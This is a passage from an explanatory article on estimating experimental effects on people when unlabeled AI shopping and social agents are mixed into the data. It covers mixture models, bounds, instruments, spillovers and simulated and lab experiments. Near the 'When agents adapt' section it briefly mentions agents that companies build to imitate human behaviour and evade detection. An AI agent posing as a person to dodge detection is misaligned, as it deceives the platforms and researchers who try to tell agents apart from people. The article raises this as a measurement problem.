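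The condition is harder to meet with more groups. Suppose the shop's visitors are people, shopping agents and price scrapers. Three yes/no measures no longer suffice, because each gives only one free number per group, and some weighting of any two groups' numbers can match the third's. Allman and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that gives each measure a rank, the largest number k such that any k of the groups' distributions are linearly independent. The three ranks must add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of groups. For three groups that is 8, but a yes/no measure has a rank of at most 2, so three of them total at most 6.

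The shop can meet this requirement by combining measures. A pair of yes/no measures has four possible values, which is enough for a rank of 3. Five yes/no measures, grouped as two pairs and a single measure, can therefore have ranks of 3, 3 and 2. This works unless the rates take exceptional values, as when two groups behave identically.

Counting equations is only a preliminary check. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three groups and four yes/no measures, which has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each free probability. Infinitely many sets of rates still fit the same data, because some of the equations repeat information in the others.

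The independence condition is the most likely to fail in practice. Visitors who scroll quickly probably also click quickly, whether they are people or agents. Allman and colleagues show that measures within a block can be related in any way, as long as three blocks are independent of each other within each group. The shop might put all its timing measures in one block and past purchases in another, and use the outcome on the assigned page as the third. But keen shoppers tend to have bought more in the past and to buy more now, so the last two blocks may well be related among people.

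Repeated observations of the same account can take the place of different measures. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, studied choices people make over time as conditions such as prices change. In a simple case, three periods are enough if the conditions take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond differently enough to the changes. For two types, the shop could follow accounts for three weeks while varying a price between two levels. They show that six periods can be enough, under further assumptions, when each choice also depends on the one before, as when someone who has just bought a tent doesn't need another.

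An account may also switch between its owner and the owner's agent. A hidden Markov model can describe this, with the current user as the hidden state. According to Allman and colleagues, three consecutive observations are generally enough to identify a two-state model if each observation depends only on who is using the account at the time.

Except for the last step of naming the groups, all of these results assume that the analyst knows how many groups there are. Kwon and Mbakop (2019), in *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models*, propose a way to estimate that number from the data. A shop that found four groups would then have to work out which of them consisted of people.

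### Fitting the model

With real data, no set of rates fits the observed shares perfectly because of sampling error, so analysts look for the values that make the data most probable, often with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts from a guess at the groups' shares and rates, then alternates between two steps.

The expectation step calculates the probability that each visitor belongs to each group, given the current guesses. Suppose the guesses happen to equal the true values in the example. For a visitor to the new page who did none of the three things, the calculation is

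people: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.038

agents: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.130

so the probability that this visitor is a person is 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.130), or about 23%. For a visitor who did all three, it is 99.8%.

The maximization step uses these probabilities to update the guesses. The new human share is the average probability over all visitors. People's new cart rate is the sum of the probabilities for visitors who filled a cart, divided by the sum for all visitors. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

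Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it without being the best overall. Also, if both groups begin with the same rates, every visitor gets the same probability and the groups never separate. Hall and Zhou recommend repeating the fit from randomly altered starting points. For medical tests, they also suggest beginning with a majority vote, which counts a patient as ill if most tests are positive. The shop could begin by counting a visitor as a person if at least two of the three measures look human.

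Even a correct model can give poor estimates when the groups overlap. Hall and Zhou simulated 250 datasets, each with 500 observations of three measures. In the harder setting, the groups' averages differed by 0.5, 1 and 2.5 standard deviations on the three measures. Their method, which assumes no particular distribution, estimated the groups' shares poorly, and doubling the sample to 1,000 hardly helped. Most of the error was bias, so averaging the results of repeated studies wouldn't have removed it.

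Rare agents cause a similar difficulty. If agents made up 1% of visitors instead of 20%, the covariance between opening reviews and coming in the evening would fall from 0.04 to about 0.0025. With 10,000 visitors, the random error in that covariance is about 0.0023, so the shop could barely tell whether there were two groups.

### Two groups without names

The main weakness of a mixture model here is that, like the Netflix model of viewers' moods, it may find groups other than people and agents. For example, it might separate a shop's loyal customers from its casual ones, because the two groups already differ in how often they visit, what they read and how much they buy.

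Suppose 95% of visitors are people, half of them keen shoppers and half casual. Keen shoppers read reviews and visit in the evening far more often than casual shoppers, and agents match casual shoppers on both measures. The new page raises keen shoppers' cart rate by 10 points and has no effect on casual shoppers, so the average effect on people is 5 points.

A two-group model fits these data perfectly. One group contains the keen shoppers, who are 47.5% of visitors, and the other contains the casual shoppers and the agents. If the shop assumes the keen group is the people, it estimates a human effect of 10 points, twice the true value. If it chooses the other group, it estimates an effect close to zero unless the few agents respond very strongly. The shop could not detect either mistake by testing how well the model fits, because all the model's statistical assumptions hold for these two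 groups.

Differences among people can break the independence assumption. In Hall and Zhou's medical example, two test results may be independent among equally ill patients but related among all ill patients, because the worst cases score high on both. They suggest a partial remedy when only one group varies in this way and the analyst already has rough estimates of the groups' shares, means and variances. When both groups vary, they find it unclear how to identify the two distributions. The shop is probably in this harder position, because people vary in keenness and agents vary by maker and by what their owners ask for.

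The shop could add a group for each kind of customer, but this requires more measures, and the shop may still have to guess which group is which.

### What would attach the labels

The simplest outside information is that agents are a minority. Hall and Zhou label the groups in their theory in a similar way, by assuming that one group's share is below one half. If the choice is between human shares of 0.8 and 0.2, this information selects 0.8. But in the shop with keen and casual customers, it would wrongly label the keen customers as agents because they are the smaller group. A rough estimate of the agents' share is more useful. If other evidence puts agents at about 5% of visitors, neither a group of 47.5% nor one of 52.5% can consist only of agents.

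Visitors of known type are better evidence. The shop could use agents that sign their requests, or run some agents itself, and see which group the model puts them in. In the example, they would all be put in the group that also contains the casual shoppers, so this check alone would wrongly suggest that the model had separated agents from people. The shop also needs to check some verified people, such as customers who have collected orders in person. The model would put about half of them in the same group as the agents, which would reveal the mistake.

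A group probably contains agents if its share jumped in September 2026, when Muse launched, and the jump was largest in the countries where Muse was available. A jump at the start of the holiday season would be harder to interpret, because casual shoppers also arrive then.

Finally, researchers may know which way people and agents differ on a measure. If people are more likely than agents to move the pointer along a path, the group that does so more often is labeled human. Like the minority rule, this decides which group gets which label but doesn't show that the groups separate people from agents.

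### When using an agent is the treatment

So far the treatment has been a page, which the shop records. A researcher may instead want to know how delegating to an agent affects spending. The treatment is then the use of an agent, which is missing from the data.

Suppose 40% of shoppers delegate some of their purchases to AI agents. In a given month, 50% of those who delegate spend more than $100, compared with 30% of the rest. Assume for now that the two groups are otherwise alike, so delegation raises the chance of spending more than $100 by 20 percentage points. The researcher asks shoppers whether an agent placed any of their orders. Of those who delegated, 80% say yes, and so do 10% of those who didn't, perhaps because they count a chatbot's advice. Comparing shoppers by their answers gives a difference of only 14 points, because each group contains some people who belong in the other.

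Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024) show in *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* how to correct this with a second imperfect measure. They distinguish a surrogate, which is an attempt to measure the treatment, from a proxy, which only has to be associated with it. Here the surrogate is the shopper's answer, and the proxy could be whether the shopper pays for an agent service, as 70% of those who delegate and 20% of the others do. The surrogate, the proxy and the outcome must be independent of each other among shoppers who delegate, and also among those who don't. If all three are yes/no variables, there are again seven free probabilities and seven unknowns.

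The method compares two tables. One cross-tabulates spending and subscriptions for all shoppers, and the other does so only for those who said they had used an agent. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen multiply the second table, as a matrix, by the inverse of the first. The eigenvalues of the result are the probabilities of answering yes with and without delegation. In this example they solve

x² − 0.9x + 0.08 = 0

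and equal 0.8 and 0.1. The eigenvectors give the chance of high spending in each group, 50% and 30%, which restores the true difference of 20 points.

The surrogate lets the researcher label the groups. If shoppers who delegated are more likely to say they did than shoppers who didn't, then 0.8 must belong to the delegators. Knowing that most shoppers who answer yes really delegated would also be enough. Either assumption is easier to defend than a label for an anonymous group of visitors, because the researcher asked about delegation directly.

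The independence condition is less likely to hold. Enthusiasts for new technology may subscribe to an agent service, exaggerate how much they use it and spend more on gadgets, which would link all three measures. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen's method lets the analyst adjust for recorded traits, such as age or past spending, but enthusiasm may not be recorded. They used it to estimate the effect of Alzheimer's disease on hippocampal volume, with the recall and orientation parts of one cognitive test as surrogate and proxy. Two parts of the same test could also share errors.

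Sampling error can also leave the quadratic equation with no real solution in a small sample. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen note that earlier methods could produce impossible probabilities in this way, and they replace the direct solution with an iterative one. The estimate underlying the iterative solution stays correct in large samples even if some of its component models are wrong, as long as certain others are right.

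### Instruments for delegation

An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only by changing whether people receive a treatment. The subscription in the last example might look like one. The standard instrumental calculation divides the difference in spending between subscribers and non-subscribers by the difference in the share who say they delegate. This gives 29 points, which is too high because reported delegation differs less between the two groups than actual delegation does.

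Economists have found ways to correct for the false reports. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen recount that Mahajan in 2006 used an additional variable that behaves like an instrument, and Lewbel in 2007 used one with three values. Three values help because they can give the researcher as many observed numbers as unknowns. Suppose the researcher offers shoppers no free trial of an agent, a short trial or a long one. For each offer, the data give the share who report delegating and the average spending of those who do and those who don't, which makes nine numbers. If the effect of delegation and the two rates of false answers are the same for all three offers, there are nine unknowns: those three quantities, plus the true share of delegators and the average spending without delegation under each offer. Two offers would give only six numbers for seven unknowns.

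These results assume that, after adjusting for recorded traits, people who delegate are comparable to people who don't. Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza (2021), in *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment*, stress this limit and cite later work showing that Mahajan's result fails without this assumption. The assumption is doubtful here because shoppers choose whether to delegate.

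A randomized offer can still put bounds on the effect of delegation when some shoppers misreport whether they delegate. Suppose a free trial raises average spending by $3 per shopper and raises reported delegation by 10 points. If the reports were accurate and the trial led nobody to stop delegating, delegating would raise spending by an average of $3 / 0.10, or $30, among shoppers who delegate because of the trial. If up to 2% of shoppers in each group misreported, the true increase in delegation could be anything from 6 to 14 points, so the effect would lie between about $21 and $50.

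Ban and colleagues derive more refined bounds of this kind. They also start from an upper limit on misreporting, and in their main results they assume that the instrument doesn't affect who misreports. A free trial might violate that assumption, because someone who has just signed up for an agent is likely to remember using it.

Unlabeled types can also undermine an instrument by violating the usual assumption that it never pushes some participants toward the treatment and others away from it. Hoshino and Yanagi (2020) point out in *Estimating Marginal Treatment Effects under Unobserved Group Heterogeneity* that hidden groups may react in opposite directions. For example, if a college introduces compulsory sport, it will become more attractive to some applicants and less attractive to others.

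Their solution is to find a separate instrument for each group, which suggests how the shop could measure an effect on people alone. Suppose it wants to know whether joining its loyalty program makes people buy more. It shows a random half of visitors an advertisement for the program that exists only as a picture. If agents read the page's code and never see the picture, only people respond to it. Suppose the picture raises the membership rate by 4 percentage points and the purchase rate by 1 point. Dividing 1 by 4 shows that joining raised the purchase rate by 25 points among people who joined because of the picture. The human share of visitors is a factor in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the shop doesn't need to know it.

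The estimate applies only to people whom the picture persuaded to join, and the picture must not affect purchases except through membership. The researcher must also know in advance which group each instrument affects. Agents that work from screenshots would see the picture, and with enough of them the estimate would again mix the effects on people and agents.

### Bounds from a ceiling on the agent share

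Every method so far needs an assumption about how agents behave. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, asked what an analyst can learn without one, knowing only an upper limit on the share of the data that is erroneous.

Suppose 30% of visitors buy on the new page and 25% on the old page, and at most 10% of the visitors to each page are agents. If the agent share is exactly 10%, then for the new page

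0.30 = 0.9 × (people's rate) + 0.1 × (agents' rate)

Agents' purchase rate must be between 0 and 100%. People's rate would be (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.9, or 22.2%, if every agent bought, and 0.30 / 0.9, or 33.3%, if none did. The same calculation for the old page gives 16.7% to 27.8%. A smaller agent share would narrow these ranges.

The lowest possible effect on humans is the lowest rate on the new page minus the highest rate on the old page, 22.2% − 27.8%, or −5.6 points. The highest possible effect is 33.3% − 16.7%, or +16.7 points. The observed 5-point difference is therefore consistent with the new page helping a great deal or doing harm.

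In general, if the observed difference is D and the ceiling on the agent share is a, the human effect lies between

(D − a) / (1 − a) and (D + a) / (1 − a)

as long as the ceiling is smaller than both the share of visitors who buy and the share who don't.

| Ceiling on agent share | Lowest human effect | Highest human effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.0 points | +6.1 points |
| 3% | +2.1 points | +8.2 points |
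| 5% | 0 | +10.5 points |
| 10% | −5.6 points | +16.7 points |

The lower bound is positive only when the ceiling is below D, so agents must make up less than 5% of visitors for the shop to be sure that the page helps people. Many page tests find effects closer to half a point, which would require a ceiling below 0.5%.

These limits assume unlimited data, and a real test adds sampling error. With 10,000 visitors per page, a 95% interval for the observed difference extends about 1.2 points either way. At a 3% ceiling, this lowers the bottom of the range from 2.1 to about 0.8 points, which is still positive.

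The extreme values would require agents to behave oddly. For the human effect to be −5.6 points, every agent would have to buy on the new page and none on the old one. The modest assumption that no more than 10% of agents buy on either page rules this out. With a 10% ceiling on the share of agents, it narrows the range to between +4.4 and +6.7 points. The shop can choose how much to assume and show how the range changes with each assumption.

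Spending has no upper limit, but the shop can still bound people's average spending. Suppose six of ten visitors spend nothing, the other four spend $20, $30, $50 and $100, and at most one of the ten is an agent. If the agent is the one who spent $100, people's average is $11.11. If it is one of those who spent nothing, the average is $22.22. With many visitors, the shop finds the lower bound by removing the highest spenders, up to the ceiling on the number of agents, and the upper bound by removing the same number of the lowest spenders. A few very large orders can make the range wide.

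The bounds are wider still if the question covers principals, the customers who sent agents, as well as people who shop for themselves. Horowitz and Manski distinguish learning about the error-free part of the data from learning what everyone's data would have been without errors. The shop's human effect concerns only the error-free part, but the effect if all customers had shopped in person also depends on what the principals would have done, which is unknown. Each purchase rate could then differ from the observed one by up to 10 points in either direction. The effect would lie between −15 and +25 points, and its sign would be certain only with a ceiling below 2.5%.

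The 1992 working paper *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* shows how filled-in answers limit what can be concluded about US household incomes for 1989. The Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share could be anywhere from 44.8% to 58.6% among households that answered fully, and from 39.4% to 63.6% among all households. Researchers face much the same problem when an AI agent fills in a survey for its owner, except that the Bureau knew it had filled in the answers.

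### When agents adapt

The approaches place their demands on different kinds of knowledge.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixing with type scores | Calibrated scores, with signals unrelated to the response within each type | Effects on people and on agents |
| Mixture model | Three measures, independent within each type, and outside information to name the groups | Group shares and effects |
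| Surrogate and proxy | Independent errors, and comparable people with and without an agent | The effect of delegation |
| Instrument that moves only people | Agents don't respond to it, and it affects the outcome only through the treatment | The effect on people who respond to it |
| Bounds | A ceiling on the agent share | A range for the human effect |

If the assumptions hold, a single estimate is more useful than a range. The case for bounds is strongest when agents change to avoid detection. A company that wants its agent to pass as a person will make it imitate the human behavior that detection relies on, which weakens any method that uses those signals. In the mixture example, suppose agents begin to open reviews and visit in the evening almost as often as people, shrinking both gaps from 50 points to 10. The covariance between these measures falls from 0.04 to 0.0016, and the shop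 needs far more visitors to distinguish the two groups. Type scores trained before the change would also be wrong.

The bounds hold regardless of what agents look like or how they respond to the page, as long as the agent share doesn't exceed the ceiling. If the shop sets that ceiling from a detector's count, the bounds depend on detection again, and the count leaves out agents the detector misses. Checking the identities of randomly chosen visitors would give better evidence, though the shop would have to count anyone who refused as a possible agent.

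Ceilings also go out of date. HUMAN Security recorded a roughly eightfold rise in agent traffic between August and October 2026, so a shop that had correctly set a ceiling of 1% in August might have needed 8% by October. The range for the same 5-point difference would have been +4.0 to +6.1 points in August and −3.3 to +14.1 points in October. It therefore helps to publish the agent share at which the conclusion would fail, here 5%, so that readers can compare it with newer figures.

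## When people and agents influence each other

Type scores, mixture models and bounds recover the human effect only if the page shown to one visitor doesn't affect what other visitors do. This condition fails on many platforms because people and agents reply to each other's posts, bid for the same items and buy from the same stock. So a person in the control group still meets agents and other people whose behavior the treatment has changed. Comparing treated people with people in the control group gives the wrong answer in this case, even if a detector classifies every participant correctly.

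### Why perfect labels aren't enough

Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 agents visit the shop on a day when it has 60 tents. On the old page, 5% of each group try to buy one. On the new page, 6% of people and 2% of agents do. When demand exceeds the stock, the tents go to a random selection of those who try to buy one.

If everyone sees the old page, 50 people and 50 agents compete for 60 tents. Each has a 60% chance, so 30 people buy. If everyone sees the new page, 60 people and 20 agents compete, so each has a 75% chance and 45 people buy. Launching the new page would therefore raise people's purchase rate from 3.0% to 4.5%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

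Now suppose the shop tests the new page on a random half of the people and a random half of the agents. Across both pages, 55 people and 35 agents want a tent, and two-thirds of them get one. On the new page 4.0% of people buy, compared with 3.3% on the old one. Even if the shop labeled every visitor correctly, it would measure an effect of 0.7 points, less than half the effect of launching the page to everyone. The agents that lost interest left more tents for people on both pages, so that benefit cancels out when the shop compares the two.

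Spillovers can also make the measured effect too large. If a new page only helps its viewers get the last tents before everyone else, a test will show a gain that disappears once all visitors see the page.

The shop wants to know the human total effect, which is people's average outcome if every participant gets the treatment minus their average outcome if nobody does. It combines the effect of a person's own page with the spillovers from everyone else's. τ_H covers only the effect of a person's own page, so it equals the human total effect if there are no spillovers.

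### Learning about spillovers from changes over time

Few platforms record who influences whom, so analysts can rarely model spillovers directly. Causal message passing instead uses data on how outcomes change over time. The experimenter treats a growing share of participants, perhaps 20%, then 50%, then 80%, and fits an equation that predicts each period's outcomes from the last period's outcomes and the current treated share. The experimenter then runs the equation forward with everyone treated and again with nobody treated, and uses the difference to estimate the total effect. The equation describes only population-wide patterns, so the method doesn't require a map of individual connections. However, the rules by which influence spreads must stay the same throughout.

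*Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (Tan, Shirani and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. Confidentiality limits the description of the setting, but the participants resembled drivers in a ride-sharing service, who affect each other when they serve the same customers. The paper compares causal message passing with an analysis that used the record of who had served whom and a basic analysis that ignored spillovers.

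Each experiment had three outcome measures. Causal message passing gave the same sign as the analysis with the full record in all six cases, while the basic analysis gave the opposite sign in four, including the measure that would decide whether to launch the first intervention. For that measure, the basic analysis showed a statistically insignificant fall, while the other two analyses showed a significant rise, which meant that the intervention did harm.

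This evidence is encouraging but limited. The two methods agreed on statistical significance in only three of the six cases. Tan and colleagues report the signs of the estimates but not their sizes, so the two methods' estimates could be far apart. Nobody knows the true effects in these experiments. Shirani and Bayati, two of the four researchers, also developed the method. The comparison covers effects on all participants together, so it does not test whether the method can separate people from agents.

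### Adding the missing types

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems*, by Overman, Shirani and Bayati, extends causal message passing to platforms with unlabeled agents. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, presents the work as a tool for policymakers, but the method and main result are the same.

In the model, a participant's outcome in each round is the sum of a baseline for the participant's type (δ_H for people, δ_A for agents), the effect of the participant's own treatment (τ_H or τ_A), the influence of all other participants, and random noise. Another participant's influence depends on whether that participant is treated in the current round and how active it was in the previous one, and is scaled by an unknown weight for the pair.

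Nobody could estimate a weight for every pair, but averaging over a large group removes the need. Let q_g be the group's human share and p_g the share of the group that is treated. Let p be the treated share of the whole platform and M the platform's average outcome in the previous round. Then

group average = q_g × δ_H + (1 − q_g) × δ_A + [q_g × τ_H + (1 − q_g) × τ_A] × p_g + α × p + β × M + γ × p × M

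The terms in δ are the baselines, and the bracket is the familiar weighted average of the effects on people and agents. The last three terms are the spillovers, which contain only platform-wide averages because differences in who meets whom average out in a large group. The members' individual types matter only through q_g, which the analyst can estimate by averaging their type scores.

The method needs groups that differ in both their share of humans and their treatment. In their simulation, Overman and colleagues sort participants by score into thirds, then divide each third by how many rounds its members spent in treatment, which gives about nine groups. They never use outcomes to form the groups, because that could bias the estimates. The groups exist only in the analysis, so members of a mostly human group still interact with everyone else on the platform.

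A least-squares fit then estimates the seven unknowns (δ_H, δ_A, τ_H, τ_A, α, β and γ) from the group averages in every round. Groups must have different treated shares in the same round, because if p_g always equaled p, the fit couldn't separate the effect of a participant's own treatment from the spillover of everyone else's. The platform's treated share must also change over time. The equation needs at least four rounds, though Overman and colleagues write that three can be enough. Its constant and three spillover terms are the same for every group in a given round, so the fit can estimate their four coefficients only from changes between rounds.

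The last step is to run the equation forward twice, once with everyone treated and once with nobody treated. The table shows the difference between the two projections when half of the participants are people, τ_H is +0.5, τ_A is −0.4, α is 0.1, β is 0.2 and γ is zero.

| Round | People | Agents | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.600 | −0.300 | +0.150 |
| 2 | +0.630 | −0.270 | +0.180 |
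| 3 | +0.636 | −0.264 | +0.186 |

In round 1, people gain 0.5 from their own treatment and 0.1 because everyone else is treated. In round 2, they gain a further 0.2 × 0.150 = 0.03 because the platform was more active in round 1. The total effect on people settles at about 0.64. Comparing treated with untreated people during an experiment would give only 0.5, because spillovers reach both groups.

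The analyst gets the column for people by setting the group's human share to 1 while leaving the platform's at 0.5. The result therefore describes people on a platform where half the participants are still agents.

### A simulated dating platform

Overman and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true human total effect as the number of participants grows, if the model is right and the scores give each group's correct human share. They then tested the estimate on a simulated dating forum with 100 "people" and 100 bots, all played by a language model. In each round, every user saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. Threads with more replies appeared more often, so users affected what others saw. The treatment replaced one thread with a sponsored story about a happy couple, and the outcome was the number of threads a user replied to or liked.

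Each simulation had four warm-up rounds, then four rounds with 20% of users treated, four with 50% and four with 80%. To learn the true effect, the researchers also ran each simulation from the same starting point with every user treated, and again with none treated. Over ten repetitions, treating everyone raised engagement by 0.505 for people and lowered it by 0.418 for bots, for an overall increase of 0.043.

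They created type scores at three levels of quality, labeled a = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which misclassified about 8%, 2% and 1% of users. The errors in the table are relative to the true human effect.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Average absolute error | Error in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, a = 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.101 | +0.062 |
| New method, a = 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.037 | −0.061 |
| New method, a = 0.9 | 0.389 | 0.116 | −0.159 |
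| Causal message passing | 0.022 | 0.483 | −0.500 |
| Causal message passing, simpler version | −0.007 | 0.512 | −0.543 |
| Treated minus untreated, all users | −0.022 | 0.527 | −0.532 |
| Treated minus untreated, scores above 0.5 | −0.028 | 0.533 | −0.560 |
| Treated minus untreated, weighted by score | −0.028 | 0.533 | −0.543 |

The new method came far closer than any of the others, but the simulation supports it less strongly than the table suggests.

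One reason is that no real people took part, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all 200 users. Its instructions described the people as generally optimistic and more motivated after a success story, and the bots as jaded users who find positive posts naive, so the opposite responses were written into the prompts. The simulation can show whether the method recovers a known effect, but not how people would react to such a story. It is also small for a theory about large groups, since nine groups drawn from 200 users have only about 22 members each.

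Oddly, the estimates also fall as the scores get better, from 0.605 to 0.389. Poor calibration looks like a better explanation than the tradeoff Overman and colleagues see, in which noisier scores create more variety among the groups but confuse the types. At a = 0.8, people's scores center on 0.8 and bots' on 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a user who scores 0.8 has a more than 99.9% chance of being a person. Nearly all of the top third of users are people, but their average score is about 0.87, so the method counts 13% of them as agents and raises its estimate for people to make up for agents that aren't there.

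By a rough calculation, unmixing groups with these miscalibrated scores would turn a true effect of 0.505 into about 0.84 at a = 0.7, 0.66 at a = 0.8 and 0.56 at a = 0.9. The reported estimates fall in nearly the same proportion, but each is about 30% lower than the calculated value. Miscalibration would therefore explain the decline, while some second error pulls all three estimates down. The two errors almost cancel at a = 0.8, which may be why that setting did best. Calibrating the scores without fixing the second error would then make the a = 0.8 estimate worse.

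The failure of the simpler estimators is also hard to explain. Overman and colleagues attribute it to people and bots responding in opposite ways, together with spillovers. But the comparison that kept only users with scores above 0.5 had few bots to offset people's responses, since between 92% and 99% of the users it kept were people, depending on the scores. If seeing the story had raised a person's own engagement by 0.5, this comparison would have given an estimate between 0.43 and 0.50, but it gave −0.03.

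In a typical round, people who saw the story were no more active than people who didn't, so most of the total effect must have reached people in some other way. Each user's mood carried over into the next round's prompt, and the simulation drew a new random treatment group every round, so many "untreated" people had seen the story earlier. This carryover could hide the effect when the two groups are compared within one round. It explains the result only partly, because people's engagement rose sharply once the treatment began.

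These results also conflict with the fitted equation, which uses the same α, β and γ for people and agents. If spillovers affect both types equally, the whole gap between their total effects (0.923) must come from the effects of their own treatment. Removing nearly all the bots should then have raised the simple comparison by about 0.4, but it hardly changed. Either the equation describes the simulated forum poorly or the comparison has an undetected problem.

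Equal susceptibility is doubtful on real platforms as well. A cheerful forum may draw people into more conversations and leave an agent's behavior unchanged. Suppose half the participants on a platform are human, and spillovers raise people's engagement by 0.2 but don't affect agents' engagement. An equation that allows only one spillover value for both would estimate it at roughly 0.1, so the estimated human total effect would be about 0.1 too low. The proof by Overman and colleagues allows the average influence received to differ between people and agents, but then applies the combined average to every group. An analyst could instead let the three spillover terms vary with a group's human share, which would add three coefficients to the fit.

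### When people adapt to the agents around them

Even an accurate estimate of the human total effect applies to the mix of people and agents in the experiment. People may respond differently to the same treatment when more agents are present. The road-choice experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* gives the clearest evidence of this.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had groups of 20 play a commuting game for 40 rounds. Players chose between two identical roads, and travel time rose from about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road to 100 minutes if everyone took it. An even split gave everybody 60 minutes. Before choosing, players saw a tip naming the less crowded road from the previous round, along with a warning that many drivers might now switch to it.

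In groups of only GPT agents, 3% followed the tip. Nearly all stayed on the crowded road, and trips averaged about 96 minutes. In groups of people, 51% followed it and trips averaged 62 minutes. The researchers then ran 24 mixed groups of 20 players, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which. In the table, imbalance is how far a road's share of players was from one half, on average. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when everyone took the same road.

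| Agents among 20 players | People following the tip | Imbalance predicted from fixed responses | Actual imbalance | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 83% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

The predictions assume that people and agents behave as they did in groups of their own kind. In a room of five people and 15 agents, 51% of the people and 3% of the agents would then take the suggested road. That is about three of the 20 players, or 15%, so the predicted imbalance, measured as the distance from one half, is 0.35. The agents did keep avoiding the suggested road, but the people increasingly took it, which brought the room closer to an even split. If all 15 agents take the other road, the imbalance is at least 0.25, even when all five people take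 the suggested one. The actual imbalance came close to that limit.

A researcher who had studied only the rooms with five agents would have predicted an imbalance of about 0.33 with 15 agents, but the actual figure was 0.26. The researcher would also have missed the difference in travel times, because people's and agents' trips took almost the same time when there were five agents. With 15 agents, people's trips were on average 37 minutes shorter than agents' trips.

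People didn't need to know how many agents there were to find the road that agents avoid. When the agent share was 25%, 50% and 75%, people's estimates at the end averaged 63%, 67% and 69%. They tended to switch roads after a slow trip and stay after a fast one, which is enough to lead them to that road.

However, the researchers filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so the number of agents was tied to when participants arrived and how long they waited. Some rooms also had to run on later days, after the researchers had seen earlier results. In the registered test, imbalance grew with the agent share (p = 0.004), but the test treats the eight sets of three rooms as independent. Treating sets that shared a recruitment period as one unit gives p-values of 0.06 and 0.25, although these are the lowest values those checks could have produced.

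The pattern within each session is more convincing, because recruitment order can't easily explain it. In the first few rounds, people in the different rooms followed the tip at similar rates, 65% of the time with five agents, 64% with 10 and 62% with 15. By the last ten rounds, the rate was still 65% with five agents but had risen to 87% with 10 and 95% with 15.

This kind of learning is a problem for causal message passing, which assumes that the rules of influence stay fixed during the experiment. The equation for mixed platforms also has coefficients that stay the same between rounds, and they describe a platform with one particular share of humans. Dividing participants into mostly human and mostly agent groups for the analysis doesn't help, because both groups have been interacting with the same mix of participants.

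A second experiment suggests that the effect of adding agents can change direction as their share grows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had participants describe an abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds and measured how similar the final descriptions were. Similarity was 0.695 in an all-human group. It was about 0.75 when agents made up 12.5% of the group, 0.53 at 33.3%, 0.59 at 50% and 0.725 at 75%.

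At the lowest agent share, the group settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit, but at the highest, it settled on the agents' vocabulary of triangles and squares. Average similarity across all participants hides this difference, as a pooled effect can, so its recovery doesn't mean that people had returned to their earlier behavior. The participant counts suggest that each share was tested with only one group of 24, so ordinary differences between groups might explain some of the changes in similarity. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 33.3% condition with a smaller model from the same family, similarity also changed, from 0.53 to 0.725.

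### One person behind several participants

Spillovers also arise when several participants belong to the same person, such as a shopper and the shopper's cloud agent, and see different pages.

*On Online Experimentation without Device Identifiers* (Shankar, Sinha and Fiterau, 2024) studies this problem for people who use several devices. The experimenter assigns treatments to devices, but what happens on each device also depends on what its owner has seen on the others. The same reasoning applies to a person and an agent if the person tells the agent what to buy.

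Suppose each shopper appears in the log twice, once in person and once through an agent. Average spending per visit rises by $2 if one of the two visits has the new page and by $4 if both do, whichever visit leads to the purchase. The shop assigns pages to visits by separate coin flips. Among visits with the new page, the shopper's other visit also has it half the time, so the average gain is $3. Among visits with the old page, the average gain is $1. The shop therefore measures a difference of $2, half the $4 gain that a full launch would bring.

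*The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) shows that when every site and device has the same treatment probability, the raw estimate equals the true effect divided by the number of records per user. With three records per user, the shop would find a third of the effect. If the probabilities differ, the error can go in either direction.

A shop that knew which visits came from the same shopper could limit its comparison to shoppers who got the same page on every visit. That would keep half of the shoppers with two visits, but only 6% of those with five and 0.2% of those with ten. Shankar and colleagues' method can work with less information. For each device, it needs a list that includes all of the owner's other devices but may also include strangers' devices, such as a list of every device at the same network address. It treats each person's true exposure as a hidden variable and estimates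 it from the rough exposure the list implies. In their experiments, it had less bias than the standard estimators.

Cloud agents make such lists harder to compile. An agent in a data center doesn't share its owner's home network address, so a list based on network addresses would omit it, and the method requires lists that omit nothing. A login, payment card or delivery address could link the agent to its owner. The method also assumes that spillovers occur only between devices with the same owner, so it wouldn't account for competition for the last 60 tents.

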